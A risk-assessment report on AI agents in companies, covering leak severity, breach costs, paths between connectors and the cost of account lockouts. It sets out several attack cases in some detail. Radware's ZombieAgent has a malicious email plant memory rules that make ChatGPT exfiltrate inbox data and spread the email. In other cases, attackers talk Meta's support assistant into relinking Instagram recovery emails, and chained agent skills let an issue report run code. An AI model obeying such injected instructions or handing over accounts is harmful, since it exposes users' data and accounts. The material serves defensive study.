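A small leak can do more harm than a large one if the data is more sensitive. Leaking 50,000 business email addresses may produce a wave of spam, but leaking one person's address could put them in danger if they are hiding from a violent former partner. Combining data can also make it more sensitive. A list of names and a list of appointment times are each fairly harmless, but together they may reveal who attends a cancer clinic. Agents are good at combining data in this way because they search several sources to answer one question. Matsuoka warns that an agent's memory can also gather facts from many past conversations and make them all available to a single compromised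 session.

The number of people whose data is exposed depends on the agent's access and on how often the attack works. EchoLeak operated with one employee's permissions, so a successful email to a junior employee would have exposed less data than an email to the head of personnel. If an agent runs on company-wide credentials, a single message could expose every customer's data.

Early detection can limit how many records an attacker steals, though it cannot recall those already taken. If an attacker extracts 100 customer records a day, a company that finds and contains the breach in three days loses 300 records. A company that takes 241 days, the average in the 2025 edition of IBM's annual study of breach costs, loses 24,100. Early detection also gives attackers less time to misuse stolen passwords, and people whose details have leaked can watch for fraud sooner.

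A faster alarm helps much less when an agent can export the whole customer database in one request, because the disclosure is over in a few seconds, before any investigator could react. In that case, a cap on the number of records per request protects more people than a faster alarm.

### What the cost figures can support

IBM's study is probably the best-known source for the cost of a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data by interviewing people at breached companies. It adds up what each company spent on detecting the breach, notifying people and responding, and estimates how much business the company lost. The average cost in the 2025 edition, which covered 600 organisations, was $4.44 million, lower than the $5.89 million Cross cited for breaches caused by prompt injection.

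A company can use these figures to check whether its own estimate is plausible, but it should not use $5.89 million as the cost of every possible leak. The average covers only incidents that companies discovered and regarded as breaches. It can also hide very uneven losses. Nine breaches costing $1 million each and a tenth costing $50 million would average $5.9 million.

A company also can't safely divide the average cost by a number of records to get a price per record. Lawyers and investigators may cost almost as much for 1,000 records as for 10,000, so a price per record would underestimate the cost of small leaks and overestimate the cost of large ones. It would also be the same for a patient's diagnosis as for a newsletter subscription.

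The company would do better to estimate the main costs of a particular leak itself. Suppose an agent exposes the records of 2,000 customers. The company expects to pay $150,000 for investigators and lawyers, and $20,000 for notices and support at $10 per customer. It also expects 3% of the customers (60) to leave. At $1,500 in lost future profit each, that adds $90,000 and brings the total to $260,000. If 10% left instead, the lost profit would be $300,000 and the total $470,000. The company's guess about departures therefore matters far more than the cost of notices, which a single average would not show.

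These sums cover only the company's losses, not the time customers spend dealing with fraud or the distress of someone whose medical history has become public. A company that ranks leaks only by its own expected costs will undervalue harm to people who cannot easily leave or sue, such as its employees.

### Whether disclosure should always rank first

Some disclosures do little harm even though they cannot be reversed. In 2025, criminals stole data from a Salesforce database in which Google kept details of prospective advertising customers. Google said the data was basic business information, such as company names and contact details, and that much of it was already public. The theft therefore exposed little that was secret, although the thieves could use the details to make fraudulent calls more convincing.

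The EU's data protection law also treats some disclosures as less serious than others, even if all of them are permanent. A company normally has to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it, but not if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

The rule gives even stranger results when a company compares agents. Suppose one agent could leak the names of 400 businesses that visited a trade fair, and another could suspend the accounts of 2,000 employees for a day. If a lost day costs $300 per employee, the second agent could cost the company $600,000. A company that always put disclosure first would still spend its time protecting the visitor list.

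Other kinds of harm can be permanent too. An agent that deletes a database and every backup may destroy data for good. A payment to a criminal may be impossible to recover, and a patient who misses an operation because of a locked system cannot regain the lost time. Permanence is a reason to take these harms more seriously as well, so it is a weaker reason to treat disclosure separately.

The rule still has some merit as a default. A company can usually count the accounts an agent could lock, but it seldom knows everything in a mailbox or an old shared folder. A leak from there might expose anything from lunch plans to an unannounced merger and the finance director's password. Backups and spare administrator accounts also give a company some protection against deletion and lockout, but there is no equivalent for a secret that has already leaked. So it is reasonable to rank an agent with access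 to unexamined files near the top until someone has checked what they contain.

Once the company knows what the data contains, it can rate the harm first, then use permanence to rank harms of similar size. A leak of patients' diagnoses would rank above an outage with the same estimated cost, because the company can end the outage but can't undo the leak. The trade-fair list would stay near the bottom. Credentials need a separate rating based on what they unlock. A leaked password for the canteen's menu page matters little, but one for the identity system could let an attacker take over every account in the company.

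## Unauthorised actions and how far they spread

When an agent has several connectors, one that looks harmless alone can supply the missing step in an attack, as web access did for the customer-case agent. A company that approves connectors one at a time can miss this risk if it also rates them separately, though separate ratings work for an agent with a single connector.

### Counting paths between services

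Suppose an agent can read and send email, read and edit customer records, read a file store, and reset passwords in the identity system. Anything the agent reads might influence anything it does, so there is a path from each service it can read to every other service it can act in. If the agent can read *r* services, act in *w* and do both in *b*, there are *r* × *w* − *b* paths, because pairings of a service with itself are excluded. In this example, the agent can read three services, act in three and do both in two, which gives 3 × 3 − 2, or 7 paths.

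| The agent reads | It then sends email | It then edits customer records | It then resets passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Same service | A stranger's message changes a delivery address | A stranger's message locks out an employee |
| Customer records | Every customer's details go to an attacker | Same service | Text a customer once typed locks out an employee |
| File store | Confidential files go to an attacker | A planted file changes a delivery address | A planted file locks out an employee |

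If the company adds a chat service that the agent can read from and write to, the number of paths rises from 7 to 13. A reviewer who looked only at the chat service would see one new connector and could easily miss the six new paths. An agent that can read from and write to all ten of its connectors has 90 paths.

The count doesn't measure severity. A wrong delivery address may lose the company one parcel, while the path from customer records to email could expose every customer. The formula also leaves out some dangerous routes. It excludes an agent that reads a mailbox and emails the contents to an attacker, because both actions happen in the same service. It also covers only direct steps, so it misses cases where text from an email sits in a customer record until a billing agent reads it a week later.

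### Which paths matter

A path deserves attention if it can expose protected data to someone who should not have it, or let an outsider's text lead to an action with serious consequences. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. They examined 13,598 skills that had passed the security review of ClawHub, an online marketplace, and found 612 insecure chains. In one, the first skill reads a software project's public issue reports and the second installs and runs software. A stranger could therefore run code on the user's machine by writing an issue report, although neither skill is malicious.

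On average, 79.2% of the chains of skills worked when the researchers tried them on nine combinations of agent software and model. They also tested two simpler ways of finding chains. With the model GLM-5.1, only 16.5% of the chains found by matching the skills' labels worked, and 18.2% of those found by following the connections between skills, compared with 85.6% of those from the full method. A company that treats every connection between skills as a danger will therefore probably be wrong most of the time.

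Checking components individually still has some value. Only 13.7% of the insecure chains consisted entirely of skills that a single-skill scanner had labelled safe, so most of them included at least one skill that it had not labelled safe. But a company cannot tell from a warning about one skill which other skill would make it dangerous.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give another reason to distrust raw counts in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They took 651 ClawHub skills that each passed their safety policy and checked all 211,575 possible pairs for dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Their scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs. After reviewing 200 of the flags by hand, with two models assisting, they estimated that only 18.2% of all the flags were real risks. That would leave roughly 4% of the pairs, or more than 8,000, as real risks.

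Experiments have given different results on how much combining skills changes what a model does. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 0% to 1.4% of the time, on average, with one skill or none, and 34% to 36% of the time with two skills together. Wang and colleagues found that models complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when they had no skills installed. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues asked for the harmful action outright, so a model could comply without using a skill. The other experiment tested whether an agent would use one skill to act on a target it had found with another, which is closer to what happens when an agent reads a hostile email.

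Passing data between tools can also do harm when nothing leaves the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a database tool that handles confidential data and a planning tool with weaker access controls, meant for ordinary internal information. Each works correctly alone, but when an agent passes data from the first to the second, employees with access to the planning tool could see records they are not allowed to see in the database.

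### From a low-risk tool to a payment

The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrates how individually acceptable decisions can add up to a serious loss. The agencies do not present it as a real incident.

| Step | What happens | Why it may look acceptable on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch | Staff no longer have to handle routine approvals |
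| 2 | Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions | Each agent stays within its own permissions |
| 3 | An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow | The tool holds nothing valuable |
| 4 | The attacker sends crafted requests, and the agent carries them out with its own privileges | The requests come from inside the usual workflow |
| 5 | The agent changes contracts | It has permission to edit them |
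| 6 | The agent approves payments, and no alert goes off | It has permission to approve them |
| 7 | The logs record actions by a trusted agent | The entries look legitimate, which delays detection |

The agencies do not say what the attacker changes in the contracts. Suppose the attacker changes a supplier's bank account number, and the agent then approves an $80,000 invoice. If the finance system checks the account number against the contract, it finds a match because the attacker has changed it there.

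The maximum completed effect is the payment, which loses the company $80,000, although the attack started with a tool that nobody considered important. Assessors who rated each system separately could miss this risk. They might reasonably call the risk to the contract store low, since staff can restore an earlier version in minutes, and be reassured that the payment system checks against the contract.

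Rechecking permissions at each request, as the agencies recommend, would help if the agent's access had become outdated since launch, but not if the company still wanted the agent to edit contracts and approve payments. In that case, the company would have to remove one of those permissions or keep account numbers where the agent cannot change them.

### ZombieAgent

ZombieAgent is a set of attacks on ChatGPT that researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated in 2025. In *ZombieAgent*, Radware reports that the demonstrations mainly used the Gmail connector, but that the same techniques could work through any connector that lets ChatGPT read outside content, including those for Outlook, Google Drive, Slack, Teams, Jira and GitHub.

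In the simplest version, the attacker sent an email and waited for the user to ask ChatGPT for help with their inbox. ChatGPT then leaked private data through OpenAI's servers before the user saw anything. Radware (2026) warns that the victim's company would have no record of the leak on its own computers or network, because it happened in OpenAI's cloud.

Another version of the attack stayed active in new chats, so the attacker could keep collecting data. After the user shared a malicious file once, ChatGPT stored two rules in its memory. One made it follow instructions in the attacker's email whenever the user sent a message, and the other made it save any sensitive information the user shared. The researchers could also change a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

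ChatGPT also leaked email addresses from the inbox, so the attacker's server could spread the attack by sending the same malicious email to each address. Making the Gmail connector read-only would not have prevented this, because ChatGPT did not need permission to send email. Radware says a worm-like campaign inside a company is possible, but it does not name any victims, and it sells protection against such attacks.

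ChatGPT needed only to read Gmail in these demonstrations, but it could also read and write its own memory, fetch web pages, and send data out by requesting a web address. Counting memory and the web as services, it could read three services and write to two of those three, which gives 3 × 2 − 2, or 4, paths between services. The attacks used several of these paths, and a company that counted only the Gmail connector would have missed all four.

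OpenAI had already tried to separate some of these functions by preventing a chat from using memory after it had used a connector. However, Radware found that a chat could still use memory first and a connector afterwards, which was enough for the stored rules to work. A company that tests whether two services are separate therefore needs to test them in both orders.

Radware reported the attacks on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days later. The fix restricts which links ChatGPT will open. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent may automatically open an address only if an independent index has already recorded that exact address on the public web. An address created to carry a user's data is unlikely to be in the index. If an address is not in the index, the agent has to look elsewhere or the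 user sees a warning.

This blocks one way for data to leave, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does not make a page's content trustworthy. An agent could still read a hostile email and take a harmful action in a connected service without opening any link.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

A theft in August 2025 affected many more companies, and the attacker did not have to manipulate a model. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce so that it could use their sales records. The attacker stole the access tokens for these connections and used them to query the records directly.

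Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the intrusion to March 2025, when the attacker got into the company's GitHub account, where it kept code. The attacker later entered Drift's cloud systems on Amazon Web Services and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the cloud systems, or why the tokens were in the latter.

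In Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. The data included details of users, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. On 9 August, the attacker also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

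The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A customer might have pasted a key into a support case years earlier, and anyone who found it could try to enter a system never connected to Drift. The company would not find that system in a list of Drift's connectors. Google's account describes the search but no break-in that used a stolen key.

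Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers to "a small number of customers", which may mean small compared with its customer base. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected (The Hacker News, 2025). That is probably a large undercount, since Palo Alto Networks, itself affected, puts the number at "hundreds of organizations" in its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025).

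Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention any stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who followed the instructions had no reason to check their records for exposed passwords.

The notice also told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. On 28 August, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer who relied on Salesloft's assessment of one connector could have left the others open for eight days.

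Google then revoked the Drift email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. Salesforce disabled Drift on 28 August and, later that day, every other Salesloft connection, although investigators had found no sign of malicious activity in those. It restored those other connections on 7 September but kept Drift disabled. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, though some of its connections to other services were restored later.

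The case is good evidence of what connectors can do once someone else controls them, though the way the attacker got in is not evidence of how easily someone can manipulate an agent's model. It also shows that harm can spread between companies that have no dealings with each other. Google's Tyler McLellan, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, said that one token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to tokens for any organisation linked to Drift. Even a customer that had reviewed its own connectors perfectly might not have known how its supplier stored the tokens.

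Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports a later case in June, when the company cut off another outside app, Klue Battlecards, after detecting unusual activity that may have exposed customers' data.

### Reversing an action

Once an unauthorised action has happened, the damage depends partly on what it takes to reverse it.

| Class | Examples | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restored from a record | An edited contract file, a changed delivery address, a false entry in an agent's memory | An intact earlier version and a way to identify the change |
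| Corrected with another party's consent | A payment to the wrong account, an order, an amendment that a supplier has signed | Agreement from the bank, recipient or supplier |
| Not reversible | An email someone has read, exported records, deleted data with no copy | Nothing can restore the earlier position, so the company can only limit further harm |

Reversing an agent's action may take a lot of work, even when the company has the records to do it. Suppose an agent changes 200 supplier records on Monday, and staff make 60 legitimate changes before anyone notices on Thursday. Restoring Monday's backup would wipe out all 260 changes. If the company has a log that identifies each change and the earlier value, it can reverse the agent's 200 and keep the rest. If the agent can delete the log, as in the agencies' patching scenario, the company may lose that option. The agencies recommend giving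 agents no write access to logs.

Salesloft's customers faced a similar problem even though the attacker had not changed their records. While the connection to Salesforce was off, both systems kept running separately, and eventually their data no longer matched. Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile the two sets of records before it could turn synchronisation back on.

An action can also become harder to reverse over time. If a company holds payments until the next morning, it can cancel a fraudulent one from its own records that evening. After the money has left, the company needs help from the bank or the recipient. Once a criminal has withdrawn the money, the company may never recover it. Delaying an action by a few hours can therefore move it into a class that is easier to reverse, without changing the agent's permissions.

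When an attack crosses several services, reversing one step may leave the others in place. In the procurement example, staff could restore the original contract in minutes, but that would not recover the $80,000. A company should classify the whole path by the step hardest to reverse, so permission to edit contracts belongs in the same class as the payments that depend on them.

### Whether permissions and approvals keep services apart

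Many security specialists would say that a company can avoid most of this by giving each agent narrow permissions and requiring approval for important actions. If the services are separate, the company can go back to assessing them one at a time.

The Drift case gives this reply some support. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker could reach only the Google accounts in a company that were specifically connected to Drift. Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce and says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Palo Alto Networks found that its breach was limited to its customer database. Salesloft's main application runs separately from Drift, and investigators found only limited reconnaissance there. The attacker may have been more interested in Drift, but these limits did not depend on a model recognising an attack.

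A company can also remove many paths by changing how it sets up its agents. If an agent has ten connectors that all read and write, making seven of them read-only cuts the number of paths from 90 to 27. Dividing the ten connectors among five agents, with two each, cuts it to 10. The agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what one may pass to another. Without those controls, the count of 10 is too low, because two agents that exchange free text or share a folder can pass an attacker's instructions between them.

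Narrow permissions are less useful when a small action can set off a much larger one. Goel describes a coding agent that runs in a restricted environment but can start the automated process that releases new software. That process has passwords for the company's live systems, so permission to start it may give the agent far more power than its name suggests. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, an agent that could start such a process behaved unsafely in all ten runs without a policy check. The test was too small and artificial to estimate a rate for real companies, but it shows that assessors need to consider what a tool can start as well as what it can do itself.

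Ordinary permission checks also apply to one request at a time. The procurement agent may be allowed to both edit a contract and approve a payment, so each check will correctly let the request through. To stop the attack, the system needs a rule about the sequence, such as blocking payment to any account number that the same agent has changed in the past 30 days. Such rules take work to write, and a bad one could delay payments to suppliers that really have changed banks.

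Approvals can cover cases that nobody has written a rule for, but only if the people giving them have time and the right information. An agent that asks for 300 approvals a day would take up two and a half hours of an employee's time at 30 seconds each. Goel warns that people who face too many requests stop paying attention to them. The employee also has to see enough of what the agent did before the request. An employee who saw an $80,000 invoice beside a matching contract would probably approve it. If the screen also showed that the agent had changed the account number an hour earlier, most people would at least phone the supplier.

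OpenAI tries to keep such interruptions rare for links to outside addresses. Its software looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Users have fewer decisions to make and can see exactly what would be sent. Confirmation works less well if the user does not recognise a customer number or a password in the text.

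Narrow permissions and approvals are therefore worth having, but a company cannot assume that they separate its services until it has tested the paths between those services. It can start with the actions that would be hardest to reverse and trace back to everything that could influence them. An agent with ten connectors that all read and write has 90 paths between services, but if only two of those services allow irreversible actions, the company has 18 paths to test first.

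## Account lockouts, their causes and their cost

The harm from an account lockout depends largely on its cause, which determines who can restore access and how long that takes. Employees who are locked out can often get back in within the hour. A company can reasonably treat a lockout as minor, and rank it well below a leak, when someone has mistyped a password too many times, but not when an outsider controls the account and can read everything in it, or when thousands of people lose access on the same morning.

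### Four causes

An attacker can lock someone out of an account by changing the password or the recovery details, such as the email address that receives reset links. MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Access Removal* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, classes this as an attack on availability. Its examples include LockerGoga, a malicious program that changed passwords and logged users off. The best-documented case involving an agent is a wave of Instagram takeovers in 2026.

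Sign-in limits can also lock out an account's owner. Many services block an account temporarily after too many failed attempts, so an attacker can trigger the block without guessing the password. The University of Reading (2018) had this problem when a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, attacked accounts through an older email service. Each lock expired by itself, but more failed attempts could trigger it again. The university blocked 25,599 IP addresses, but the botnet kept switching to new machines. The university eventually cut off outside access to the old service, which few people used.

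The third cause is suspension by a provider or a security system. In May 2026, the password manager Dashlane suspended some customers' accounts after attackers repeatedly tried to register their own devices on them. According to *Dashlane Disables User Accounts After Suspected Brute-Force Login Attack* (Hashim, 2026), automatic defences triggered the suspensions, and Dashlane restored all the accounts by Sunday evening.

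A security system can also lock out users whose accounts nobody has attacked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes lockouts at various organisations after Entra wrongly reported that users' credentials had leaked. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap*, Microsoft had mistakenly recorded some users' short-lived tokens in its internal systems, and cancelling those tokens caused the lockouts.

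Some suspensions become permanent. Notebookcheck reports that Meta flagged a couple's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion in March 2026. The couple used the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to teach English. Meta cited its fraud rules without identifying the offending post, and rejected their appeal a week later with no further review.

Finally, a company may lock out its own users to contain an incident. In August 2025, the University of Western Australia found that someone had accessed password information, and it locked out all staff and students until they reset their passwords (Cyber Daily, *WA university forces students to change passcodes following cyber attack*, 2025).

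| Cause | How a compromised agent could bring it about | Who can restore access |
|---|---|---|
| Changed credentials or recovery details | It resets a password or adds an attacker's email address | The company or service, after checking who the owner is |
| Tripped sign-in limits | It tries wrong passwords on colleagues' accounts | Nobody has to, if the lock expires |
| Suspension by a provider or security system | It sends spam from a company mailbox, and the email provider suspends the mailbox | Usually only the provider |
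| Containment | The company cuts off everyone the agent may have affected | The company, once it considers the accounts safe |

Of these cases, only the Instagram takeovers involved an agent. There seems to be no public record of a compromised agent triggering sign-in limits or getting a company's accounts suspended, but an agent could do either without permission to manage accounts. A company that reviews only the agents that can reset passwords will therefore overlook one that can send 10,000 emails in its name.

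### The Instagram takeovers

Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025, according to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). In March 2026, it released the assistant more widely. The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings. By then, Meta had also started offering it to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with some cases in the United States and Canada. On its product page, Meta promised to resolve account problems "from start to finish".

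Attackers used the assistant to take over other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that appears to show an attacker disguising their location to seem close to the owner's home, then asking the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password. The attacker did not need hidden instructions or any technical flaw in the model.

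Meta discovered the abuse on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April, 44 days earlier. It may have started sooner, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March.

The Maine listing reports that 20,225 people were affected. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how Meta counted the 37 people affected there. Meta included users without two-factor authentication if someone had reset their password through the tool and an outsider had probably entered their account. Meta calls this figure an upper bound, because some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

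News reports have been inconsistent about whether the total is a minimum or a maximum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) gives it as "at least" 20,225, while *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (The Decoder, 2026) uses both "at least" and "upper bound". Companies using the figure should treat it as a maximum for accounts that meet Meta's criteria.

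The total averages about 460 accounts a day. At that rate, Meta could have limited the damage to about 1,400 accounts by noticing within three days. But the true rate was probably uneven, because instructions spread on several Telegram channels around 31 May. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) suggests monitoring for the same powerful action repeated across unrelated accounts.

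An attacker who got in could have read the owner's contact details, date of birth, posts, direct messages and activity history. The letter also lists connected accounts and linked services. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the attackers had accessed. The direct messages could also have exposed people who kept control of their own accounts.

Attackers also posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They took short usernames too, which they claimed were worth more than half a million dollars in total. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* mentions that the beauty retailer Sephora's account was taken over around the same time. Companies should care about more than their internal logins, because anyone who controls a retailer's account can send its customers to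 a fake shop.

Regaining access could be slow for the owners. One user said they spent six hours trying to reach a human and received four broken links from Meta's support AI, according to CPO Magazine. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that says recovering a valuable account can take weeks.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled the reset links already issued. To contain the abuse, it also put every account that might have been affected behind a mandatory security check, which locked out rightful owners until they passed it, and told owners to reset their passwords. Meta said it would fix the email check before relaunching the tool and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. According to the Maine listing, Meta formally notified users on 19 June, almost three weeks after the discovery.

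It is unclear whether Meta's first fix worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports takeovers after Meta announced the fix. It also reports a claim on Telegram that Meta had only removed a button from the app. Meta said in its letter that it disabled the vulnerable code on 31 May. The later takeovers may have used another method, but no public investigation appears to have established this.

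### Accounts with two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Reports conflict on whether it protected Instagram users. Meta said in its letter that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video said their method failed against accounts with a second factor. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had targeted such accounts but not taken them over.

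However, Android Authority reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for examining apps' code, lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication. TechRepublic's *Meta Instagram Recovery Flaw Exposed More Than 20,000 Accounts* notes that Meta had not publicly said whether the flaw could have affected some accounts with this protection.

The letter's explanation is probably right for most accounts, especially since the attackers had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. But its count cannot rule out exceptions, because Meta counted only people without two-factor authentication. Wong's account would be missing from the total even if an attacker had used the assistant to take it.

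The count also leaves out some lockouts in which nobody broke in. If an attacker reset the password but could not get past the second factor, the owner's old password would still have stopped working, and the owner would have had to recover the account.

Companies should therefore turn on two-factor authentication and keep the second factor out of the agent's control. Meta's product page lists setting up two-factor authentication among the tasks the assistant can help with. If an agent could replace both a user's password and their second factor, an attacker could ask it to do so.

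### Whether to blame the assistant

Meta's letter says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". By this account, the fault was in separate code that should have compared the email address in the request with the one on file. When the two did not match, the system should have rejected the request.

Critics blame the authority Meta gave the assistant. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but says that many others exist and that nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. Willison (2026) tells companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in one step.

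Stack Overflow's article agrees with parts of both views. It calls the assistant a confused deputy, but describes the missing ownership check as "an ordinary engineering gap" that programmers know how to close. It adds that a human support worker might have become suspicious when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. Companies often rely on such judgement without writing it into their software, and they lose it when an agent takes over the job.

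On Meta's view, a company can lower the flaw's rating after fixing it, but should also test every other recovery route that uses the same code, including ordinary web forms. On the critics' view, the rating should stay high after the repair, because the assistant could still give away accounts if another check failed. Stack Overflow's view suggests going through the agent's powerful actions one by one. If no check outside the model connects an action to the person asking for it, the assessor should assume that anyone can perform it.

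If Meta has described the bug accurately, a working check would have stopped these takeovers however persuasive the attackers were. That counts against the idea that a chatbot can never safely take part in account recovery. But the critics are right that the assistant's authority to act without a person's approval made the bug much more damaging. If the assistant had only collected requests for a person to approve, the same missing check would have exposed fewer accounts, provided the reviewers looked at the email addresses.

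The check is also harder to design than Stack Overflow's article suggests. Its sample code identifies the user from a logged-in session, but someone who needs account recovery usually cannot log in. Sending links only to the address on file works for people who have forgotten a password, but not for those who have also lost that email account or whose address an attacker has already replaced. For them, the company needs other evidence, such as a familiar device, an identity document or the optional selfie video that Meta introduced in 2025.

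Removing the assistant would also have a drawback, since it was supposed to help people who were already locked out. Meta said in December 2025 that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada, which it attributed partly to AI. That increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% to just over 13%, and it came before the assistant's wide release. Attackers can also trick human staff into giving access to someone else's account, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out. A fair comparison would therefore need the error rates of both the assistant and human staff, which Meta has not published.

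### The cost of a mass lockout

The cost of a lockout rises faster than the number of accounts because people have to wait for one another. Suppose *N* accounts lock at once and a help desk restores *r* accounts an hour. The first person waits 1/*r* hours, the second 2/*r* hours and the last *N*/*r* hours. The total is

(1 + 2 + … + *N*) ÷ *r* = *N*(*N* + 1) ÷ 2*r*

For a large *N*, this is very close to *N*² ÷ 2*r*. Doubling the number of accounts therefore quadruples the hours lost, because twice as many people wait twice as long on average. Doubling the speed of the help desk only halves the hours lost.

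The table assumes that the help desk restores 100 accounts an hour.

| Accounts locked | Hours until the last is restored | Average wait in hours | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2.5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 20 | 80,000 |

If these are working hours and a lost eight-hour day costs $300 per employee, the lockout of 2,000 people costs $750,000. The formula rests on several assumptions:

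- All the accounts lock at the same moment, and the help desk starts immediately.
- The help desk works at a constant speed and restores accounts one at a time.
- Each person loses a full hour of work for every hour of waiting and never catches up.
- Every person's time is worth the same.

Any delay before the help desk starts work lengthens everyone's wait by the same amount. If it takes three hours to find out what has happened, 2,000 people lose another 6,000 hours in total. If employees can do half their work without their accounts, the lost working time falls by half.

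The most important assumption is that accounts are restored one at a time, and whether it holds depends on the cause of the lockout. After a false alarm like the one in Entra, an administrator may be able to restore all the accounts together. If each of 2,000 people waits two hours, the total is 4,000 hours, and doubling the number of people only doubles the total. The same is true if people can reset their own passwords. After a takeover, though, the company cannot assume that whoever asks for an account back is its owner, so staff may have to verify each person individually.

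The order of the queue also matters when some people's time is worth much more than others'. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 employees run a trading desk or a hospital ward, and each hour they are locked out costs $500. The others cost $37.50 an hour. If the help desk takes people in random order, the expected cost is about $1.2 million. Restoring those 100 employees' access first reduces it to about $770,000 without any extra staff.

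A company that locks people out to contain an incident can sometimes choose how many to lock out at once. If it resets 2,000 accounts in ten groups of 200, and locks each group only when the help desk is ready, the total time people spend locked out falls from 20,000 hours to 2,000. The last group's accounts stay open for another 18 hours, which would be reckless if an attacker already had everyone's password. If the company has only a vague suspicion, the slower approach may be worth the risk.

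The formula also shows the value of limiting how many accounts an agent can change. If a person has to review the agent's work after every 50 password resets, the agent can lock out at most 50 accounts before a review, and the loss is about 13 hours instead of 20,000. The limit protects a company much less if its most important account is among the 50.

### Single sign-on and locked-out administrators

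Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens email, files, the customer database and other services. An employee who loses that login loses access to all of them and can rarely do even part of their job. Dashlane's customers faced a similar risk, because someone who cannot open their password manager may not know any of the passwords in it.

Leiden University had a mass lockout in May 2026 without any reported attack. An internal technical fault deactivated a large number of staff accounts on a Thursday evening. The next morning, Universiteit Leiden (2026) warned that people might also be unable to use other services, including Microsoft Office. By 15:45 on Friday, many staff had access again but others were still waiting, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Malfunction signing in to university services* (2026). The university told people who still had problems after reactivation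 to contact the help desk after the weekend. A reactivated account may therefore not work fully, in which case the formula would underestimate the loss.

Single sign-on does simplify recovery in one respect. If an attacker changed 2,000 people's passwords in eight separate services, the company would have to restore 16,000 accounts, compared with 2,000 under single sign-on. This benefit disappears if help desk staff need the same login to do their work.

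The worst case is a lockout of the administrators who restore everyone else, because *r* is then zero. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the criminal group LAPSUS$ removed an organisation's global administrator accounts to shut it out completely, and another group, Akira, deletes administrator accounts before encrypting a victim's data. If a company needs two working days to regain control, 2,000 employees lose 32,000 hours before the help desk restores the first account. They then lose another 20,000 hours in the queue.

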